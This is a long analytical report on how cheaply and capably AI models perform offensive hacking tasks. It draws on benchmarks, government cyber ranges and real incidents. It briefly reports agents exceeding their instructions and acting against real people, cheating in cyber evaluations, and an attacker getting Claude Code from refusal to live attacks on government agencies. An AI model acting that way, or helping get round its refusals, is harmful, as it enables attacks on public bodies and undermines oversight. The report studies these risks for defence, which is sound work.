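Later models solve more tasks, though not always more cheaply. *DoGNAVY-Exploit* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists public results on 869 of ExploitGym's tasks, with 293 successes for GPT-5.6 Sol, 247 for Claude Mythos 5 and 129 for GPT-5.5. A full run of GPT-5.6 Sol would cost about $127,743, or $436 per success, against $239 for GPT-5.5. Compared with GPT-5.5, its 164 additional exploits would add about $590 each to the cost of a full run. Irregular, a firm that tests models for their developers, likewise reports in *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that GPT-5.6 Sol's cost per success is equal to or slightly above GPT-5.5's.

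In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real, current software and devices, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. The testers had planted no flaws, so solving a challenge sometimes required finding a zero-day. Astra's successful runs were also much cheaper, assuming the same price per token. But that saving can disappear if developers charge more per token for a new model. Mythos Preview's list price per output token, for example, was five times that of Opus 4.6.

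OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, reports a perfect score for Astra on ExploitBench. OpenAI doubted the result because the model might have seen the older flaws in training, so it built a new set of 20 flaws disclosed between June and August. It reports that Astra did much better on this set than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens. *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary by the Italian technology firm noze, puts Astra's score on the new set at 39%. If that is right, the perfect score is weak evidence of how well Astra would exploit a flaw patched this week.

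OpenAI and Irregular also describe Astra's limits differently. In OpenAI's expert-led tests, the model broke out of a hardened browser, meaning one with its extra protections on, and separately took full control of a hardened operating system. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither Astra nor GPT-5.6 Sol solved any challenge in Irregular's top difficulty band. The two companies may mean different things by "hardened", and OpenAI's experts may have steered the model towards better targets. Anthropic's published comparison of its newer models is less specific. It says that Claude Mythos 5.1 matches or exceeds Mythos 5 across Anthropic's internal cyber tests.

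The lowest published prices on ExploitGym come from open-weight models. Wang, Guo and colleagues built a system that coordinates several agents. It solved 79 of 225 tasks with GLM-5.2, at $4.80 per attempt, and 157 of 485 with GLM-5.3, at $20.91 per attempt. Even if every skipped task is counted as a failure at the same price per attempt, each success cost about $53 with GLM-5.2 and $116 with GLM-5.3, well below GPT-5.5's $239. But the team's own security experts chose the tasks, and the skipped ones might have cost more per attempt. The result still shows that the software around a model can lower the price as much as a new model can.

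### Attack and defence per dollar

All these tests measure what the attacker's work costs. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) applies the same spending limits to attack and defence tasks. The attack tasks were 39 hacking puzzles from professional competitions. The defence tasks were 31 questions, worth 10,300 points in total, about two past intrusions at a fictional company. The model had to answer them by searching security logs.

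GPT-5.5 did best on attack, solving 94.1% of the puzzles at $1.16 per solved puzzle. Claude Opus 4.8 did best on defence, earning 93.9% of the points at $2.98 per 1,000 points. These prices don't show whether defence costs more than attack, because solving a puzzle and earning 1,000 points take different amounts of work. It is more useful to compare the same model's scores at different budgets. The table shows scores with spending capped at $0.80 per task and with the full budget, normally $2.10.

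| Model | Attack: $0.80 → full budget | Defence: $0.80 → full budget |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% → 94.0% | 74.1% → 81.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% → 74.4% | 91.3% → 93.9% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% → 86.3% | 73.0% → 73.0% |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 43.9% → 43.9% | 73.8% → 77.8% |

Kassianik and colleagues conclude that extra spending helps attack more reliably than defence, where careful choice of searches matters more. Their strongest evidence is DeepSeek v4 Flash, which gained ten points on attack and none on defence. Doubling its defence budget again, to $4.20, raised its score by less than one point. The other models' results are weaker evidence. GPT-5.5 gained more on defence than on attack, Opus 4.8 had little left to gain on defence, and DeepSeek v4 Pro could not gain on attack because its full attack budget was only $0.75.

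The defence scores are also too high. The intrusion data have been public for years, and GPT-5.5 earned 54.9% of the points from the questions alone, without the logs. Opus 4.8 earned half the points the same way. The exercise covers only investigation after a break-in, not patching, which is where small public bodies fall behind.

*CyberChainBench* (2026) tests both exploiting and patching flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. Higher spending did not reliably bring better results on either task. DeepSeek V4 scored 36.6% on exploiting flaws at $0.37 per case, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 20.2% at $14.92. On patching, Gemini scored 1.1% at $21.86 per case, so a defender who buys the wrong model can spend more than the attacker and fix almost nothing.

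Token prices are unlikely to be a hospital's main obstacle. Opus 4.8's whole investigation cost $28.80 in tokens and paid look-ups. That figure excludes the cost of a system to store and search the logs and an analyst to check the answers, and a hospital with two IT staff may have neither.

### Who ran the tests, and on what

Anthropic employees tested the company's own models in both the patch study and the zero-day report, and OpenAI tested Astra. Developers gain attention from impressive results and can choose which ones to publish. Outside work partly addresses this concern. University researchers designed ExploitGym, though staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google co-wrote the paper and Anthropic helped to run Mythos Preview. On ExploitBench, Anthropic ran its own models and the benchmark's creators verified the results. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks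 and placed Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 and GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead. That supports Anthropic's claim of a jump in exploit writing but doesn't confirm the dollar figures.

Most of the exploit tests also ran with the developers' safeguards switched off, under programmes for approved researchers. When Wang, Schiller and colleagues turned OpenAI's filters back on, these blocked GPT-5.5 before its first action in 88% of cases, and it made no progress towards an exploit in the rest. In the test by Kassianik and colleagues, Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 attack attempts, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106. After OpenAI verified the researchers' account, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 9% to 87%, although other things may have changed between the runs. A criminal with an ordinary account would therefore not get these exploits at these prices simply by asking,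 but no developer controls access to open-weight models in this way.

Both the eight Firefox exploits built from patches and the 181 from the earlier test worked against the browser's engine running on its own, without the outer barrier that keeps a malicious web page away from the rest of the computer. An attacker would need at least one more flaw to get through that barrier. The Windows chains gave full control of a complete system, so they are closer to something a criminal could use after getting inside.

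None of the prices includes wages, and people disagree about how much skilled labour the models still need. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues say that Anthropic engineers with no security training asked for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning. Outside users say in Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) that the models may still need considerable expertise to work well in real settings. Both accounts are plausible, because the engineers worked at the company that built the model and could use its testing tools, while outside users had to fit the model to their own systems.

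Most of the tests supplied the target, so their prices do not cover v, the cost of each attack. The main samples consist of browsers, operating systems and popular open-source projects, which experts have searched for flaws for years. They do not include the specialist programs that public bodies depend on, such as a hospital's records system or a police force's case software. Far fewer people have looked for flaws in those programs, so they may be easier to exploit. However, an attacker may struggle to get a copy of software sold only to hospitals, whereas anyone can download Firefox for free.

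## Laboratory tests: carrying out a whole network attack, and the models attackers can obtain

After breaking into one machine, an intruder who wants a hospital's patient records still has to spread through the network and find the data. This work makes up much of v, the cost of each attack, and until recently it needed skilled people. Researchers test how much of it a model can do by running an agent in a cyber range, a simulated network built for practising or testing attacks and defence.

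### Two simulated networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built two such ranges. "The Last Ones" imitates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the steps into nine milestones, the last of which is to steal data from a protected internal database. The agent starts with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens. To complete the range, it must carry out all 32 steps in one attempt without human guidance. "Cooling Tower" simulates an attack on an industrial control system, the kind of computer system that runs physical machinery.

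In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview failed on "Cooling Tower" because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the result is weak evidence of how well it can attack industrial equipment.

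AISI then received a newer version of the same model, which completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three of ten, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in three of ten. With only ten attempts, three successes are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, and six with about 26% to 88%, so some of the improvement between versions may be luck.

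Neither range had active defenders to watch for the intruder, disconnect machines or reset passwords, and the agent faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access, but said it could not tell whether the model could attack well-defended ones. The ranges are closer to a small council whose alerts go unread until Monday morning than to a bank with a security team on duty all night, although the council's network may be larger and nobody has planted a route through it for the attacker to find.

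### Adding some defences

A newer range, "Doing Life", resembles "The Last Ones" but has basic protections. Every machine runs anti-virus software, outdated protocols are turned off, and machines must sign their traffic so that nobody can tamper with it on the way. Anthropic published AISI's results in its system card, or test report, for Claude Opus 5. The protections had kept every model from completing the range's 23 steps, though Opus 5 reached step 22 in its best attempt, and Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview reached step 21. "Doing Life" has no active defenders either, so nobody acts on the signs of attack that its tools record.

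On the older ranges, Opus 5 completed "The Last Ones" in eight of ten attempts but never completed "Cooling Tower". Mythos Preview is still the only model to have completed that range in AISI's published results.

In the spring, AISI said it would test models on ranges with active monitoring and real-time response. As of 26 October, its blog listed no results from such tests. Its cyber posts that autumn were mostly about agents exceeding their instructions, including an incident in which agents in a routine test acted against real people and organisations. In July, AISI had reported cheating in all its cyber evaluations, which makes the scores harder to interpret.

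The nearest substitute is CyScenarioBench, a set of simulated attacks built by Irregular. Its networks have monitoring that responds to the attacker, and simulated employees, some more careful than others. In Anthropic's runs on nine of the scenarios, Opus 4.8 succeeded in 24.4% of attempts, Opus 5 in 33.7% and Mythos 5 in 47.0%. Irregular reports a 59% success rate for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra succeeded at least once on nine of ten scenarios.

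However, Astra was hardly better than GPT-5.6 Sol at evading detection, scoring 52% to Sol's 51% in Irregular's separate exercises on that skill. If this holds on real networks, organisations that watch their alerts and act on them keep an advantage over those without monitoring staff.

### How long a task a model can finish

Because AISI has so few ranges, it measures the pace of progress on a larger set of short tasks, each testing one skill, such as reverse engineering a compiled program or attacking a web application. Its main measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a chosen success rate, usually 80%. Task length is the time a human expert would need. If a model solves 95% of ten-minute tasks, 80% of half-hour tasks and 40% of four-hour tasks, its 80% time horizon is half an hour. AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a time horizon of 16 minutes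 when limited to 2.5 million tokens per task.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised that estimate to 4.7 months. A time horizon of 16 minutes would grow to about 45 minutes in a year at the slower rate and about 94 minutes at the faster one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

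AISI does not know whether those two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. Later evidence from Anthropic suggests an isolated jump. Its newer models have improved at about the old pace, from a higher starting point, on its index of general ability, which combines many benchmarks. Hacking ability may follow a different pattern.

Leaving any one model out of the February estimate still gives a doubling time of between 4.1 and 5.0 months. *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, which uses five other sets of tasks, finds a doubling time of about five months. AISI also cites the research organisation METR, whose results on software tasks imply 4.2 months. The human times are less reliable, because AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest.

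The test suite is now nearly too easy to measure the limits of the newest models. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and solved the sixth after AISI removed the token limit. Researchers find a model's time horizon by finding the task length at which it begins to fail, so they cannot measure one for a model that hardly ever fails. The suite can show that the newest models complete tasks that take an expert about a day, but not how much longer a task they could complete.

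### What more tokens buy

The limit of 2.5 million tokens keeps results comparable over the years, but it understates what newer models can do. AISI raised the limit to 50 million tokens per attempt in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with Irregular. Models solved about 8% of the study's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. Models released in November 2025 made better use of the extra tokens than older ones, whose results tended to level off.

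The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the tokens used:

success rate ≈ a + b × log₂(tokens)

Here a and b are constants for a given model and set of tasks, and each doubling of the budget adds about b to the success rate. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, so each adds about five percentage points. Another five points would take 100 million tokens per attempt. An attacker with more money therefore succeeds more often, but each improvement costs more than the last.

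An attacker's best token budget for each attempt is often well below the maximum. Suppose a model solves a hard task in 1% of attempts with 5 million tokens, 20% with 20 million and 25% with 50 million. If every attempt uses its whole budget, a success takes an average of 500 million tokens with the smallest budget, 100 million with the middle one and 200 million with the largest. AISI and Irregular found this pattern on their harder tasks. Very short attempts almost never succeed, while very long ones waste tokens after the model has made a fatal mistake or run into a problem it cannot solve.

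With a limit of 50 million tokens, each attempt at these tasks cost AISI about $10 on average and never more than $60. On "The Last Ones", models were still making progress when they reached 100 million tokens, so the completion rates probably understate what a better-funded attacker could achieve.

### Would a human expert be cheaper?

Soon after AISI published its April results, Bowley objected in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* that a person could still do the job more cheaply and reliably. Bowley estimated that one attempt by Mythos Preview cost about $880. With three successes in ten attempts, each completed attack would cost between $2,900 and $3,500. An expert who needed 14 hours, at British rates of $125 to $190 an hour, would cost between $1,750 and $2,625 and would be far more likely to succeed on the first attempt.

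AISI's own estimate is now 20 hours, and newer models fail less often. The table repeats the calculation with these changes, dividing Bowley's $880 by the success rate. This assumes that an attempt costs the same with each version or model.

| Who carries out the attack | Success rate | Cost per completed attack |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 | about $2,930 |
| Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | about $1,470 |
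| Claude Opus 5 | 8 of 10 | $1,100 |
| Human expert, 14 hours | assumed certain | $1,750–$2,625 |
| Human expert, 20 hours | assumed certain | $2,500–$3,800 |

On these figures, the models are now cheaper than the expert. The $880 figure is extrapolated from the costs of Opus 4.6, however, and other estimates differ widely. AISI later put an Opus 4.6 attempt of 100 million tokens at about $85. Mythos Preview's price per token was five times as high, which suggests about $425. Breunig's figure was $12,500, which would make the expert much cheaper. That works out at $125 per million tokens, compared with less than a dollar for AISI's $85 estimate. The lower estimates are probably closer, because most of an agent's tokens come from rereading earlier text, which developers usually bill at a discount.

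Even if Opus 5 cost $1,400 per attempt, 16 times AISI's figure for Opus 4.6, it would still cost no more than Bowley's cheapest expert. The commentator Zvi writes in *Claude Opus 5* that Opus 5 is half the price of Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5.

Bowley's point about reliability has held up better. An attacker can make up for failures by running several agents at once. If each has a 30% chance of success and their failures are unrelated, four agents have a 76% chance of at least one success. On a range, failed attempts only use up tokens, but in a hospital, one clumsy attempt could alert the IT team and ruin the others, so an expert who works quietly may be worth the higher price. Speed doesn't clearly favour the models either. Opus 4.6's best attempt took around ten hours to complete 22 steps, which Bowley estimates would take an expert about six hours.

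The expert's price is also what a legitimate consultant charges, and a criminal gang might pay less or find nobody with the skills at any price. None of these figures includes the cost of getting into the network or extorting money afterwards, so they are only part of v.

### Which models attackers can obtain

AISI and Anthropic ran these tests with safeguards off, as in most of the exploit tests. Developers reserve the least restricted versions of their strongest hacking models for approved users, as Anthropic does with Mythos 5.1. When OpenAI announced Astra's safeguards in September, it said a small group of testers would get the model's most advanced cyber abilities first, followed by defenders in a programme called Daybreak Blue.

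The public gets the same models with more restrictions. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, is Mythos 5.1 with added filters. On most interfaces, when the filters flag a request as cyber-related, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic therefore considers Fable 5.1 no more useful for hacking than Opus 4.8. The company lets anyone use Fable 5.1 to search source code for flaws, which it considers mainly defensive work, but blocks searches of finished programs. Such safeguards sometimes fail, and Anthropic calls defeating its own "extremely difficult, though not impossible".

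Attackers can avoid these restrictions by using open-weight models, whose users can often remove the refusals the developer trained in. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that these models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which the Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Opus 4.6, released in February. The higher figure comes from the ranges, where GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI trusts the range comparison less because it has few ranges. AISI also cannot tell whether a model stops making progress because it lacks a hacking skill or because it loses track of what it is doing in a long task. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, was five months behind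 on the short tasks. On "The Last Ones" it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best models even when it was released.

Open-weight models were also cheaper. An attempt at a range using 100 million tokens cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro $0.28. An attacker could therefore save almost 98% on routine work by choosing DeepSeek over Opus 4.5. On a long attack, the saving is worth little if the model always stalls, because an attacker could run DeepSeek about 70 times for the price of one Opus attempt and still never reach the database.

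AISI calculated the gap using open-weight models that matched closed ones released before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and warned that open-weight models might not reproduce the jump those two had made. Within weeks, on 16 July, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which AISI tested with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. Moonshot has since released the weights, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

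| Model | Who can use it | Completed "The Last Ones" |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, later version | Approved users | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Public, with safeguards | 8 of 10, safeguards off |
| GPT-5.5 | Public, with safeguards | 3 of 10, safeguards off |
| Kimi K3 | Anyone, open weights | 1 of 10 |

Kimi K3's average is close to the 16 steps of Opus 4.6, which is five months older, so the result fits AISI's estimate of the gap. But the first model to complete the whole attack did so in April, and a model that anyone can now download did so little more than three months later. Defenders who plan around the gap in average results could therefore be unprepared for an attacker who is willing to fail nine times out of ten.

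Kimi K3 is further behind at writing exploits. On ExploitBench, a set of 41 flaws in Chrome's engine, it never gained full control, while the most capable models did so on 20 flaws on average. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* similarly reports that Kimi K3 was substantially more reliable over long attacks than earlier open-weight models but had no confirmed success against real, current software. Kimi K3 is therefore a greater danger to organisations with unpatched machines and reused passwords than to those that attackers would need a new flaw to breach.

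The size of a model is a practical obstacle, at least for small gangs. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which even at half a byte each would fill 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than an office computer has. Most criminals would have to rent powerful machines or use a company that hosts the model, and in either case the provider might notice what they were doing.

### Do the models help novices?

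Giving a skilled gang a better tool creates a different problem from enabling thousands of beginners to do what the gang does. To measure how much a model helps beginners, researchers need to compare people working with one to people working without one. Few have published such trials for hacking.

The research organisation RAND ran a test with the best chatbots of August 2025. Novices and people with technical training had up to eight hours to solve hacking puzzles. RAND found no statistically significant benefit from the AI, though this does not rule out a small one. Almost nobody solved the harder puzzles, even with the AI's help.

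In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (June 2026), Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues gave the same puzzles to agents instead of chatbots. They used Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, a publicly available tool that lets a model run commands itself. The agents solved every puzzle in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. Their instructions contained no meaningful security knowledge, and a person stepped in only when a process froze.

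The change probably has a lot to do with agents doing the work themselves. A chatbot's user had to understand the advice, type the commands and make sense of the errors, so a lack of skill was a bigger obstacle. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone able to install Claude Code could now solve these puzzles, and that novices can probably exploit many unpatched systems now or very soon.

Their second study, however, included no novices. The researchers operated the agents themselves and could recognize a solved puzzle or a frozen process. The puzzles also had no defenders. A beginner attacking a clinic would have to choose the target, get in, judge whether the agent was making progress and avoid being caught. A trial that gave beginners an agent and a defended network would measure how much of this they could do.

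## Records of real attacks: whether AI has changed what attackers do

Laboratory tests measure what a model can do when researchers choose the target and keep the logs. After a real attack, investigators often don't know which tools the intruder used, and they can't rerun the attack without AI to see what difference it made.

### Disclosures and time to exploit

Reports of software flaws have risen sharply. Randy Rose of the Center for Internet Security, a nonprofit that supports American state and local governments, puts disclosures at about 4,274 in October 2025 and 17,060 in October 2026 (Quinlan, 2026, *AI is supercharging vulnerability discovery*). He attributes the rise to more people looking for flaws at the same time, with better AI tools, rather than to software suddenly getting worse.

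Rose adds that about 90% of disclosed flaws are not practically exploitable. If that share was the same in both months, the number of exploitable flaws still rose fourfold, from about 430 to about 1,700. The work for IT teams grows with the full count, because someone has to work out which disclosures affect the software they run. A council runs only a small part of the software concerned, but October's total averaged 550 disclosures a day.

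Disclosures mostly come from people who want the flaws fixed, so the number of disclosures does not show that attackers are finding more. The security firm Rapid7 (2026) counted 146 severe new flaws in 2025 that attackers had used, up from 71 in 2024. Those 146 were 0.8% of the flaws disclosed. Rapid7 counted only seven in 2022, and the twentyfold rise since then may partly reflect better record-keeping. Its figures end before disclosures surged in autumn 2026.

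Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* gives a mean time to exploit of minus seven days, compared with 63 days in 2018. *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now*, from CERT-EU, the cyber security service of the EU institutions, takes this to mean that exploitation typically happens before a patch exists. But the mean can be negative even when most exploitation follows the patch. Suppose attackers first exploit one flaw 60 days before its patch, another 10 days before, and three others 5, 10 and 20 days after. The mean is minus seven days, but the median is plus five, and three of the five attacks came after the patch.

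Zero-days have this effect because spies can use one for a long time before anybody notices. In the mean, a single flaw that attackers used for a year before its patch cancels out 36 flaws that they first used ten days after theirs. The mean would also fall if investigators got better at tracing old zero-day attacks.

Rapid7 measured the time from a flaw's publication to its appearance on the US government's list of exploited flaws. In a year, the median fell from 8.5 days to 5.0, and the mean, which a few slow cases pull up, fell from 61.0 days to 28.5. The two firms measure between different events, so their figures are not comparable, but both found that the time had shortened.

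A patch can still help when the time to exploit is negative, meaning that attackers used the flaw before the patch was released. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* describes a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint, a program for sharing documents, that at least two groups used before the patch and three more afterwards. A hospital that installed the patch promptly would have prevented the three later groups from using that flaw against it.

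None of this shows that AI caused the change. As Kutscher notes, Mandiant's data end in December 2025, when most models still failed at writing exploits and months before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. CERT-EU notes that state-linked groups have long run research programmes to find flaws on a scale that most defenders cannot match. AI may have sped up some of the attacks in 2025, but the mean does not show which ones.

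### What AI did in documented attacks

Individual cases are better evidence, because investigators sometimes recover the attacker's files and AI developers can see how customers use their models.

The clearest case involving public bodies comes from Mexico, where an intruder broke into nine government agencies in 2025 and 2026. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, an essay from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, says that one capable person used Claude Code and ChatGPT to survey hundreds of servers and rework exploits faster. Claude Code refused to help at first, but 40 minutes later it was carrying out live attacks. MITRE's *Server Software Component*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, records that the intruder also had Claude Code plant a back door on the public website of SADM, Monterrey's water utility.

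CSIS thinks this attacker achieved far more than they could have without AI, though the attacker still directed every stage of the intrusion. In the cost formula, AI lowered v, the cost of each attack, by replacing human assistants. The attacker had to know what to ask for and whether the answer was right.

In an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, an AI agent reportedly carried out most of the tasks, from surveying the targets to stealing their data. CSIS considers the case significant but one of the first confirmed of its kind. The attackers were probably a Chinese state-sponsored group, so the case is weak evidence of what an ordinary criminal could do.

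Similar reports followed in 2026. *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems* (2026), from the security firm Hunt.io, describes a campaign whose targets included an Indonesian ministry and the archives of the Kuomintang, a Taiwanese political party. Earlier, in July, the firm described a separate operator who used Claude Code and DeepSeek in intrusions across four countries. Hunt.io says the models were a working part of both operations.

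Criminals have also begun to use agents. Talos, the research arm of the network equipment maker Cisco, followed a group it calls UAT-10147, whose victims included governments and universities in countries such as Brazil, Canada and Vietnam. The group used agents to refine exploits, work out why attempts had failed and automate tasks after a break-in. Talos has moderate to high confidence that the group belongs to an emerging class of criminals who use agents to attack at scale.

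CyberInsider reports that some of the group's exploits were publicly available and that its target list held about 170,000 web addresses. A list this long is consistent with the prediction that, as attacks become easier, they will reach organisations that criminals used to ignore, but criminals scanned the internet for weak servers long before they had AI, and the group may never have successfully attacked most of the addresses.

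Analysts disagree about how much AI helps people with little skill. CERT-EU points to FunkSec, an apparently unskilled ransomware group that briefly became the most prolific in the world with largely AI-generated tools. CSIS, discussing the same group, says that AI-generated attack tools often contain serious errors that less skilled users frequently miss. It expects moderately skilled groups to gain most, because they know enough to check a model's work but lacked the staff to operate at the speed AI allows.

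The most fully documented case of AI use in CSIS's essay is a fraud in which North Korean workers used AI to invent identities, disguise their faces in video interviews and hold three or four remote jobs at once at Western technology firms. OpenAI confirmed that the workers had used its models for job questions, coding assignments and interview preparation.

### The attacks on American water systems

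In July 2026 attackers disabled industrial controllers, the small computers that run pumps and valves, at more than 30 water systems in Minnesota, according to *CISA warns hackers are increasingly targeting US water systems after Minnesota attack* (Stanciuc, 2026). By 1 August facilities in seven states had reported break-ins (Moon, 2026, *Cyberattacks hit water facilities in seven states across the US*). The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) later counted more than 100 water systems targeted in July. The effects included changed passwords, boil-water notices and a return to manual operation (TechRadar, *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026*).

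The official evidence about AI comes from a different document. On 19 August, the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies published *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (NSA, 2026), a warning about one maker's controllers. The NSA's announcement (2026) says attackers were using AI-generated scripts to survey American controllers and develop ways of attacking them. It names water treatment among the targeted sectors but does not mention the July attacks or explain how the agencies knew that AI had written the scripts. CyberScoop quotes the agencies as calling the scripts "an evolution in threat actor capabilities". The NSA did not immediately respond when CyberScoop asked who was behind the attacks.

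*AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) connects the scripts with the water attacks because both involved the same kind of device. Experts told Sabin that attackers once had to spend time obtaining such a device or studying its manuals, and that AI now saves them much of that time. This explains how AI could have helped the attackers in July, but it isn't evidence that AI did help them.

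AI's part in the July attacks is unproven, because there is also a simpler explanation. Many of the controllers were reachable from the internet, and CISA advised disconnecting them. Jones (2026) reports in *What we know so far about the hacking campaign* that suspicion has fallen on groups linked to Iran, and Sabin notes that suspected Iranian hackers have long studied such equipment.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

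PHP is a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites. In October 2026 its maintainers issued emergency patches for two critical flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, which security researchers had reported after audits using OpenAI and Google models. The maintainers had to warn everyone at once, so the case tested the fear that attackers would use AI to develop a mass attack from a patch before most people could install it.

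Word of the flaws leaked early. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites (Irei, 2026, *PHP2Shell postmortem*). The first attempts to use the flaws came on 17 October, four days before the patches, according to Arghire (2026, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*). If an attempt counts as an attack, PHP2Shell's time to exploit was minus four days.

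Attempts to exploit PHP2Shell were far more common than break-ins. Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* that by 22 October the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked. Japanese banks still went offline. Four days later Sanabria, a security practitioner, had seen evidence of success only against decoy servers researchers had set up to attract attackers. None of the publicly available exploits appeared to work, though two security firms apparently had unreleased ones that did. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported the same.

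Real break-ins had already begun. The security firm Dream found 24 compromised firewalls, the devices that filter traffic between a network and the internet, and dated most of the attacks to 23 and 24 October. Greig (2026), in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*, reports that the attacker narrowed a list of about 19,000 firewalls to 240 targets in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. On 22 of the 24 compromised firewalls, the attacker only left a way back in. The attacker went further on the other two, which appeared to belong to an environment affiliated with the US government. Dream thinks the attacker probably still has access to that organisation's internal network.

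Jones (2026), in *Palo Alto Networks firewalls compromised in chained attacks using PHP2Shell*, reports that the firewalls' maker confirmed attacks on a small number of customers. Jones puts the total at 25 firewalls and management servers and describes the attacker as assisted by AI. Dream's evidence of AI assistance is that someone had installed Claude Code and used the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi. This doesn't show that a model wrote the exploit. The attack came two or three days after the patches, which is consistent with the laboratory tests, in which models needed hours, but a skilled team might have managed it without AI.

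Dream says the exploit was made for this kind of firewall, and dozens of experts told Greig's publication that most uses of the PHP flaws would need such tailoring. This helps explain why no mass attack followed. In the cost formula, an attacker incurs F again for each product, and N counts only the machines running a suitable version of that product. PHP's popularity therefore made the flaws look more profitable than they were. The need for tailoring would protect less if exploits became cheaper to write, because tailoring is part of F.

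By 30 October attackers had not compromised any site running WordPress, the popular website software, according to *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress* (Arghire, 2026). Over 22.6 million systems were still potentially affected. *PHP2Shell* (2026), by the security firm Kaspersky, gives a higher count of nearly 30 million servers still without the update two weeks after the patches. By then a second round of patches was available. On 23 November researchers reported another related flaw, which reopened the same line of attack, according to *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026).

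Ferreira (2026) reports in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* that the maintainers had known of the bug for two years. If so, a lack of AI did not keep them from fixing it. Ferreira blames long-standing technical debt, which fits Pesoli and colleagues' point about maintainers' time.

In December Irei asked whether the response had been an overreaction. The quiet weeks are evidence against the strongest forecasts, in which AI gives any criminal a working exploit within days of a patch. But the alarm may still have been necessary, because it led some organisations to patch or disconnect systems that attackers might otherwise have reached. Sanabria hoped that the publicity had at least got IT teams the support they needed to patch their most critical systems.

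### How intruders usually get in

CSIS published its essay after the announcement of Mythos Preview and before the summer and autumn cases. CSIS argues that fears of autonomous attacks with new zero-days are distracting defenders from the more ordinary problem that AI makes existing methods faster, cheaper and more accessible. It found little evidence that AI was producing new malicious software or zero-day exploits at scale.

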